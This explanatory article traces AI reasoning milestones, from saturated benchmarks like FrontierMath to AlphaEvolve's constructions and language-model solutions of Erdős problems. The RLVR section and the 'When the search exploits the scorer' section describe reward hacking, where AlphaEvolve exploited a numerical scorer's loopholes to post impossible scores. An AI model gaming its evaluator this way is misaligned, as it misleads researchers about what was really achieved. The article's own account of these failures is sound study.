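# Milestones for AI reasoning: from matching experts to new mathematics and unknown software flaws

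## Why matching experts stopped being enough as a test

In artificial intelligence research, reasoning means getting from a question to its answer through intermediate steps, as in a proof, a calculation or the search for a fault in a program. Most systems that now do this are large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write code and carry on an argument. Researchers have long measured the reasoning of such systems against that of people, by setting problems that someone had already solved and counting how often the system's answers matched the known ones.

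Since 2025 AI systems have produced results that such a count can't measure, because no answer key exists for them. They have settled open problems, which are precisely stated questions that the published literature doesn't answer, and they have found previously unreported security flaws in software.

### Tests with an answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. In a human-imitation benchmark, experts write the questions and work out the answers, the model answers without seeing theirs, and the score is the share of questions on which the two agree. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example. It contains 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps. One is about the capacity of two deans' schools, and its answer is 150. Mint reports in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* that children between nine and twelve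 scored 60% on this material and OpenAI's model scored 55%, which delighted the researchers.

Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes how one such test after another became saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K a little more than two years after the benchmark was released. On MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, an average computer science doctoral student scored about 40% and 2021 models scored about 5%. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024.

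A model can beat most people on a test like this, but it gets no credit for improving on the answer key. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of points that fit some condition, the author believes the answer is 17, and the model finds a valid arrangement of 18. The grading program compares 18 with 17 and marks the answer wrong, as it would a careless guess.

The other weakness is that a model may recall an answer rather than derive it. Models train on much of the internet, where the question and its answer may already have appeared. Researchers call this contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, citing a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, that it comes in degrees. At one extreme, the training data contains the full solution. Towards the other, the model recombines known results and techniques, which can amount to legitimate research. Both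 cases receive the same score, and even specialists can find it hard to tell where a given solution falls between them.

### Learning from people, and learning from a verifier

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, sets a similar ceiling. The model processes human text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word the author wrote, by minimizing the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the whole corpus. A model that did this perfectly would write as the people in the corpus do, mistakes included. It might still connect facts that no single author knew, but the objective doesn't reward it for being right where the authors were wrong.

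Laboratories then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has a different objective. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a verifier, meaning any procedure that decides whether a proposed result is right, gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. Training makes the steps in rewarded attempts more probable and the steps in failed ones less probable, then repeats with the updated model. This raises the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], over problems x and the model's own attempts y, which can be computed without a human solution. A new argument that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as one from a textbook, so where a verifier exists, learning need not stop at the human level. Many training problems do come with an answer that a person worked out, but the model may reach that answer by a method no person has used.

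This training works only if the model can solve the problems at least occasionally, because if every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. If the verifier has a flaw, the model learns to exploit it, since any answer that passes earns the reward. Many subjects also have no good verifier. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei of OpenAI contrasts proofs, which readers can agree on, with poetry, which they mostly can't. Researchers also disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

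The strictest verifier for mathematics is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of the software, the kernel, accepts or rejects each logical step, so readers need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Translating a mathematical statement or proof into a language such as Lean is called formalisation. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

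Lean's kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to read that statement and judge whether it captures what mathematicians meant. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry". A careful checker therefore compares the statement with a trusted copy and rejects any assumption beyond Lean's standard axioms, as Adamczewski and Bloom do.

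### Older yardsticks

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that passes has shown it can converse like a person. Superhuman ability would be a handicap in this test. Turing expected the machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect answers would reveal that it was a machine.

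In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test of originality named after Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. An artificial agent passes the Lovelace test if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke, and its designer, with full knowledge of its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions, cannot explain how it did so. That was a demanding standard for hand-written programs. It fits neural networks poorly because no designer can trace a given sentence through billions of parameters. If an explanation requires such a trace, almost anything a language model writes would pass, including nonsense, but if "it learned this from its training data" is enough, hardly anything would. Either way, the result depends on what the designer can explain, not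 on whether the output is any good.

Move 37 is a better precedent. AlphaGo, a go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, played it in March 2016 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and professional commentators at first suspected an error. The program had learned from human games and then from games against itself, and it estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game. The episode showed that a system that learns from a verifier (here the rules of go, which decide who has won) can depart from human practice and benefit from doing so. But a win is only weak evidence that any one move was good, and go is a closed system in which checking the result takes almost no effort.

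In 2019 a group of researchers, including Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, set the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The AI would receive the problems and return its proofs in Lean, so that the kernel could check them. Google DeepMind came close to this format in 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, the level of a silver medal. Skuse notes that people had first translated every problem by hand, and that AlphaProof's share of the work took three days.

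A year later, the formal route turned out to be unnecessary. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six 2025 problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits, for 35 points out of 42, the lowest score that earned gold. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Scientific American reports that 26 of the 630 students scored higher. These results are good evidence that a model can sustain a coherent argument over several pages. They are not evidence of discovery, because the people who set an Olympiad problem already have its solution, and they don't establish all-round competence. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, complaining in February 2026 that systems with Olympiad gold "sometimes still make mistakes on elementary maths".

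At the same summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed what The Asia Business Daily, in *DeepMind CEO*, calls the "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be impressive because the model would have derived a major discovery rather than recalled it, provided the training text contained no later knowledge. Telling a modern model to forget what came later is unreliable, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so the test requires a model trained from scratch on old documents. One of the largest models of this kind, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text published before 1930. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to transcribe the scanned pages because those tools can introduce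 present-day facts.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks. The researchers question a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and a right answer about anything after the cutoff means that later knowledge has got in. Even a right answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. Failure on the Einstein Test would also be hard to interpret, because the model might lack the ability or there might not be enough text from 1911 and earlier to train a strong one. The examiners would also still be marking against an answer they know.

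### FrontierMath and the end of the line

FrontierMath was probably the most determined attempt to keep the answer-key format useful. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built it with funding from OpenAI and released it in November 2024. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that more than 60 mathematicians helped write original, unpublished problems. Tier 1 problems are at the level of hard undergraduate and Olympiad problems, Tier 2 at that of advanced graduate courses, and Tier 3 near that of the exploratory questions of an early doctorate. The leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Tao thought the hardest ones might remain beyond AI for several years.

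Epoch AI added Tier 4 to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each writer spent some weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason and run Python code using up to a million tokens, and it must submit a short program that returns the answer. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model can earn the point with a numerical shortcut or a lucky assumption.

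Writing these problems had already shown how small the gap between experts and models had become. In spring 2025 thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to finish the set. Each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve earned its writer $7,500. Participants could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan their e-mail and learn the questions. After two days they had ten problems that they could solve and the model could not. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, they also discussed a "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians could not solve, which would leave nobody able to write the answer key.

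The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at launch. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, or 15 of the 48 problems then in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% in September 2026, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved in any earlier attempt, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launch. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

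The test changed while scores rose from 5% to 97.6%, so the scores don't form a single curve. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. Across all four tiers, 42% of the problems had faults. Months earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had recorded a grading fault on one problem that had denied GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 credit for correct answers. A flawless model would probably have lost marks on the first version of the test. Epoch found many of the faults by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the problems before mathematicians reviewed them, so by then models were helping to correct the experts' answer key.

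Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had been reciting answers, they should have done better on the 28. Instead, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those and 55% on the other 20, although Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* cautions that the difference is not statistically significant. Epoch has since turned to problems that no mathematician has solved.

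### Judging a result without a key

Software security has the same two kinds of test. A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and a benchmark built from such entries has an answer key, because people have already found the flaws. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw unknown to those responsible for the software, so no fix exists. When testing Astra, OpenAI worried that models had seen older flaws in training, so it built an evaluation from vulnerabilities of the previous three months and asked for working attacks on them. Astra scored 39.0%, against 5.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, which can't be seen from the score. OpenAI says it is disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

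A finding of that sort needs several separate judgements, and it can pass some and fail others.

1. Is it correct? OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and three of them presumably fail here, since, as the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, records, they have been withdrawn from the group that had no Lean proofs.
2. Is it new? GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it skipped much of the work with the help of a 2011 preprint unknown to the problem's author.
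3. Does it matter? Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems behind him, and many of those that AI has solved were obscure ones that yielded to simple changes in well-known techniques, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.
4. Who or what produced it? A proof fails this question when its announcement leaves out the prompts and exchanges behind it, because an expert user may have steered the search to an unknown degree.
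5. Does anyone understand it? OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, on 8 September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians still trying to follow it some seven weeks later, by which time a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had shown that the Lean proof and the written paper do not match.

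## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: searching for programs that beat known records

Many open problems in mathematics have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, if the goal is to find the largest set of points with some property, a computer can confirm that a proposed set has the property and count its points. Google DeepMind built FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space") for such problems and described it in *Nature* in December 2023. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it produced one of the first language-model-driven results on open problems.

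### The FunSearch loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that people give FunSearch two pieces of code. One is an evaluator, which scores the output of each candidate program. The other is a skeleton, a working program that contains one short function for the search to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps.

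1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It pastes them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and adds the opening line of a new version.
3. The language model writes the rest of the new version.
4. The evaluator runs the program with the new function in place. FunSearch discards it if it takes too long or returns something invalid, and otherwise stores it with its score.

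FunSearch's language model stays the same throughout a search, and progress comes from the better programs that accumulate in the database. The researchers used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and chose it for speed rather than quality because a search needed about a million samples. To avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a strong program from a surviving island.

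Romera-Paredes and colleagues make only modest claims about the model's reasoning. They think it uses little context about the problem, and they treat the model as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

### Cap sets

The main example in the FunSearch paper is the cap set problem. It concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with addition modulo 3, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when, in each coordinate, they all agree or take the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order. A cap set is a set with no three points on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Here is a cap set of four points in two dimensions.

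| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | ● | ● | · |
| **y = 1** | ● | ● | · |
| **y = 2** | · | · | · |

None of the four points has a 2 in it, so any three on a line would have to agree in both coordinates and so be the same point. Any fifth point completes a line with two of them, as (2, 2) does with (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The same recipe works in any number of dimensions. In eight dimensions, the points without a 2 form a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 points. Much larger cap sets exist, but mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. Trying every possibility in eight dimensions is hopeless, since there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ of them.

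FunSearch's skeleton for this problem gives every point a priority, then adds points from the highest priority down, skipping any that would complete a line. The search only has to improve the priority function, starting from one that gives every point the same priority. That starting function produces those same 256 points if ties go to the point that comes first in numerical order. The best result, reached in only 4 of 140 runs, was a function that produces 512 points, more than any cap set previously known in eight dimensions.

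The output is a short program, so people can read it. The researchers noticed that the winning function compares coordinates at mirrored positions, counted from the start and from the end. They used this pattern to work out a description of the 512 points by hand.

Reading the code helped even more with the related question of how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. This growth rate, called the capacity, is the least upper bound of c(n)^(1/n) over all n, where c(n) is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. Mathematicians had shown that it lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184 by searching for a recipe that combines small cap sets into large ones. The researchers saw that its program handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the recipe unchanged.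 They restricted the search to recipes with that kind of symmetry and reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, although it closed less than half a percent of the gap between the bounds.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in May 2025. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files in any language and can run its evaluators for hours on many chips at once. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. They also report that stronger models give better results, which was not true of FunSearch, so the model now contributes more than random variety.

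AlphaEvolve also often evolves a program that searches for the object instead of constructing it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a search that uses little compute to go through millions of candidates.

Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the standard way takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

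A method of this kind forms 48 products. Each multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and further weights combine the products into the answer. Call the three sets of weights u, v and w. The method is correct if

Σ u(i, r) · v(j, r) · w(k, r) = T(i, j, k), summed over r = 1, …, 48,

where T(i, j, k) is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the result, and 0 otherwise. Each index runs from 1 to 16, so there are 4,096 equations, and anyone with the weights can check them all by computer. AlphaEvolve did not write the weights down directly. It started from a standard optimisation program and changed it over 15 mutations, adding random noise and a penalty that pushes weights towards whole and half numbers. The improved program found the weights. Similar searches beat the best known counts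 for 13 other matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The obvious objection is that people already knew how to use fewer than 49 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd published a suitable identity in 1968:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries of a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, or two such pairs, so the first product on the right requires 2 × 16 = 32 multiplications. The terms a₁a₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix and the terms b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so they can be reused across entries and each set takes only 8 multiplications, for a total of 48.

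Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but say these can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Winograd's identity shows why. Expanding its right-hand side gives b₂a₂ where the left has a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the identity fails when a₂ and b₂ are blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, and applying it recursively makes the number of operations for n×n matrices grow like n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's.

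That answer is sound, but it means the record is narrower than "the fewest multiplications for 4×4 matrices". An earlier, more specialised AI system had also reached 47 with a recursive method, though only in arithmetic modulo 2. For very large matrices, theorists have known methods with much smaller exponents since around 1980. One of the OpenAI manuscripts listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) claims an exponent of at most 9/4.

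### Sixty-seven problems

A single record doesn't show how often such a search succeeds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including Terence Tao, reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They reported every problem they tried, including the failures. Some of the problems were open, and others had known answers, which let the researchers check whether AlphaEvolve would recover them. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

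AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Novikov and colleagues had earlier reported that, on a similar collection of more than 50 problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The improvements vary a lot in size. On a problem of Erdős about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. In eleven dimensions, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, up from the previous record of 592. The proven upper limit is 868.

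AlphaEvolve's results on already solved problems give some evidence of how much it relies on the language model's memory. On several famous inequalities, it found the optimal function in one or two guesses, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the language model recognising the formula. They also tried the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality in a form that the model didn't seem to connect with the literature. The exact answer is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 without hints and about 1.533 with them.

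Claims of novelty are also harder to judge because the model may be reproducing published work from its training data. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. In four dimensions, over a finite number system, AlphaEvolve found a set slightly smaller than a published one but identical to it outside a three-dimensional slice. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it could have been in the model's training data.

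A construction meant to hold for infinitely many cases is harder to verify, because an evaluator can test only some of them. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve's construction for Kakeya sets in three dimensions to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which wrote a proof. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand.

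AlphaEvolve's users once asked it to confirm what they believed was the exact range of constants for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds. They had overlooked a condition in the problem, and it found that the range was slightly larger. This led them to propose two new inequalities, both of which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

On several well-known conjectures, among them Sendov's and Sidorenko's, AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples and found none. This says little about whether they are true.

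### When the search exploits the scorer

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the scoring instead of solutions. It happened on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself, ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, stays large for every shift t from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the area under f. A proof rules out any value above 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high.

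The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked on similar problems. Other loopholes appeared when a scorer checked a condition such as "f is never negative" only at sample points, or relied on answers from a cheap language model.

An error that produces an impossible score is easy to spot, but one that puts a candidate just above the old record would look like a discovery, so the final object needs a separate, exact check. For the 593 spheres, computation could only establish that the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰. A mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

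### Results in 2026, and who deserves the credit

In 2026 AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai (*AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*). The Ramsey number R(3, 13) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know one another or thirteen who are all strangers to one another. Raising its lower bound from 60 to 61 means finding a pattern of acquaintances among 60 people that contains neither group, and a computer can check such a pattern. The other four bounds also rose by one: R(3, 18) to 100, R(4, 13) to 139, R(4, 14) to 148 and R(4, 15) to 159. Demis Hassabis called this a major milestone for AI in mathematics. That seems generous for five increases of one, though mathematicians have found Ramsey bounds very hard to improve.

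It's harder to settle how much credit people deserve for such a result than whether the result is right. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, they provide working code and the measures used to judge improvements. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a way of computing on encrypted data, a programmer likewise supplies expert instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The few hours of preparation that Georgiev and colleagues report may also understate the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

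Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. It could not on its own beat the record for difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to some limit, but it did so after they showed it code for a classical construction. In another experiment, they told it only what size of set was achievable, and it immediately began finding much better sets.

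*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine benchmark problems. This suggests that much of these systems' performance comes from the search loop and the scorer, which others can copy. But anyone who repeats a search after publication already knows what score is possible, an advantage the original searchers lacked.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They doubt it suits problems that need a deep new idea. The method also depends on a score that rewards partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it's unclear how to score a proof that doesn't yet work.

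## The Erdős problems: hundreds of small open questions

Most of the problems Paul Erdős left behind require a proof, so they don't suit a search like AlphaEvolve's. Language models have tried to solve them by writing out arguments as a mathematician would. The first big public claim came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. But GPT-5 had found the solutions in already published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the post a misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

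The work behind the post was sound. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for checking the literature, and that it gave him a reference when he entered one of Bloom's problems. He and Mark Sellke, who had gone on leave from academia to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more.

Such searches can be hard. The answer to problem 1089 appeared as a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. But finding someone else's proof is no evidence that the model could have devised it.

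Some cases are hard to classify as either search or discovery. Google's agent Aletheia settled problem 397 by finding a counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with another AI system, separately did the same. The problem turned out to be a variant of one set in 2012 for students competing for places on China's Olympiad team. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found no sign in Aletheia's reasoning that it had copied the solution. But they could not rule out that it had absorbed the solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

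### What "open" means on Bloom's site

Bloom started the site in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he thought perhaps nobody else would use it. A catalogue described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) listed 1,221 problems from the collection as of 11 October 2026.

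"Open" on the site means that Bloom knows of no paper with a solution. In practice, as Feng and colleagues explain, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none. The label is therefore only weak evidence that a problem is difficult.

The problems vary widely in difficulty because Erdős posed questions constantly, in more than 1,000 papers and in letters to colleagues. Some are among the hardest in their fields, and others are side remarks that nobody seriously tried to answer. He offered $10 for some answers and thousands of dollars for others. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that a problem open for 50 years may not have received 50 years of effort. Erdős's wording was sometimes ambiguous, and in those cases Bloom picks the most sensible version.

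In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section. Professionals and amateurs began to discuss the problems there, and it became the place where people check AI solutions.

### Problem 728: a question that needed repair

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before leaving college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to language models in December 2025. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and claimed that it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper.

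Problem 728 came next. It concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Suppose that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. How large can the gap a + b − n be? For example, n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3 give a gap of 2 and satisfy the condition, since 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440.

The question is trivial without further restrictions, because if a equals n, both sides are n! × b! and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large. Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026, but forum members decided it settled only one reading of a vague question. They agreed on what Erdős had probably meant, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, produced a complete Lean proof on 6 January. The proof shows that even if a and b both stay below n by a fixed percentage, the gap can be about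 any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics with ChatGPT's help. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The condition is then that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r.

The proof checks this one prime p at a time. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For instance, adding 3 to itself produces two carries in base 2, none in base 3 and one in base 5, and C(6, 3) = 20 = 2² × 5. The proof therefore needs an m whose doubling produces many carries in every small prime base. It also needs none of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k to be divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Counting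 shows that the values between M and 2M that fail at least one requirement don't fill the whole range, so a suitable m exists.

Lean checked the logic, and a forum member known for finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. Barreto chose the problem and asked the follow-up question, and forum members settled what the problem was. Tao vouched that the mathematics came from the AI systems, after Barreto cleared up a rumour that a person had supplied a key observation.

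The method was less new than the result, since Carl Pomerance had published a similar argument about carries in 2015. When people on the forum asked him about the new proof, he replied that his argument should extend to a similar result, and he soon wrote up a slightly stronger one. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved problems 729 and 401 within a week, and both needed only modifications of the argument for 728.

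### Problem 281: a new proof of something nearly in print

Later in January, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. The problem starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number on the list, one chooses a remainder and crosses out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. For some lists, the integers left over have density zero whichever remainders one chooses, meaning that their share of the integers up to N approaches zero as N grows. Erdős asked whether, for any such list and any positive level, such as 1%, there is a finite part of the list that brings the share left over below that level for every choice of remainders.

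The answer is easy for the primes, because the share left over is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × … whatever the remainders are, and this product shrinks to zero. Numbers on other lists can have common factors, so the crossed-out sets can overlap in complicated ways.

GPT-5.2 Pro proved that the answer is yes, using tools from ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages. If the answer were no, then however much of the list one used, some choice of remainders would leave at least, say, 1% of the integers uncovered. A limiting argument combines these choices into a single infinite choice that leaves at least 1% uncovered at every finite stage. That share could still fall to zero when the whole infinite list is used, but an ergodic theorem shows that it doesn't after a suitable shift of the remainders. This contradicts the problem's assumption about the list.

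According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. It soon became less clear-cut, because two older theorems together already gave the answer. Harold Davenport and Erdős proved one of them in 1936, for the case in which every remainder is zero. The other, by Claude Ambrose Rogers, shows that no other choice of remainders leaves more integers over.

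Tao judged the AI proof of Problem 281 "rather different" from the earlier route, so the AI did more than retrieve existing results. But an expert who remembered both theorems could have solved the problem in a few lines. Feng and colleagues list Problem 281 in one table among eight problems that AI had fully and autonomously resolved, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as redundant with the literature.

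### Problem 1196: one prompt and a different first move

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős scored each primitive set by summing 1/(a log a) over its members a, which gives about 0.91 for the example above. He conjectured that the set of all primes has the highest score, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved it in 2022. Problem 1196 is about primitive sets whose members are all large. Erdős guessed that their maximum score falls towards 1 as the smallest allowed number grows. Lichtman had also tried to prove this, without success.

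In April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*) that he hadn't known what the problem was. He sent the answer to Barreto, who saw that it might be important and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as quite poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it.

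The proof relies on a formula that was familiar in neighbouring areas but nobody had applied to this kind of question. One can picture the idea as a random walk down through the whole numbers. Each step divides the current number n by one of the prime powers that divide it, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, the walk can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with weights log 2, log 3 and log 2. These add up to log 12, so the probabilities add up to 1.

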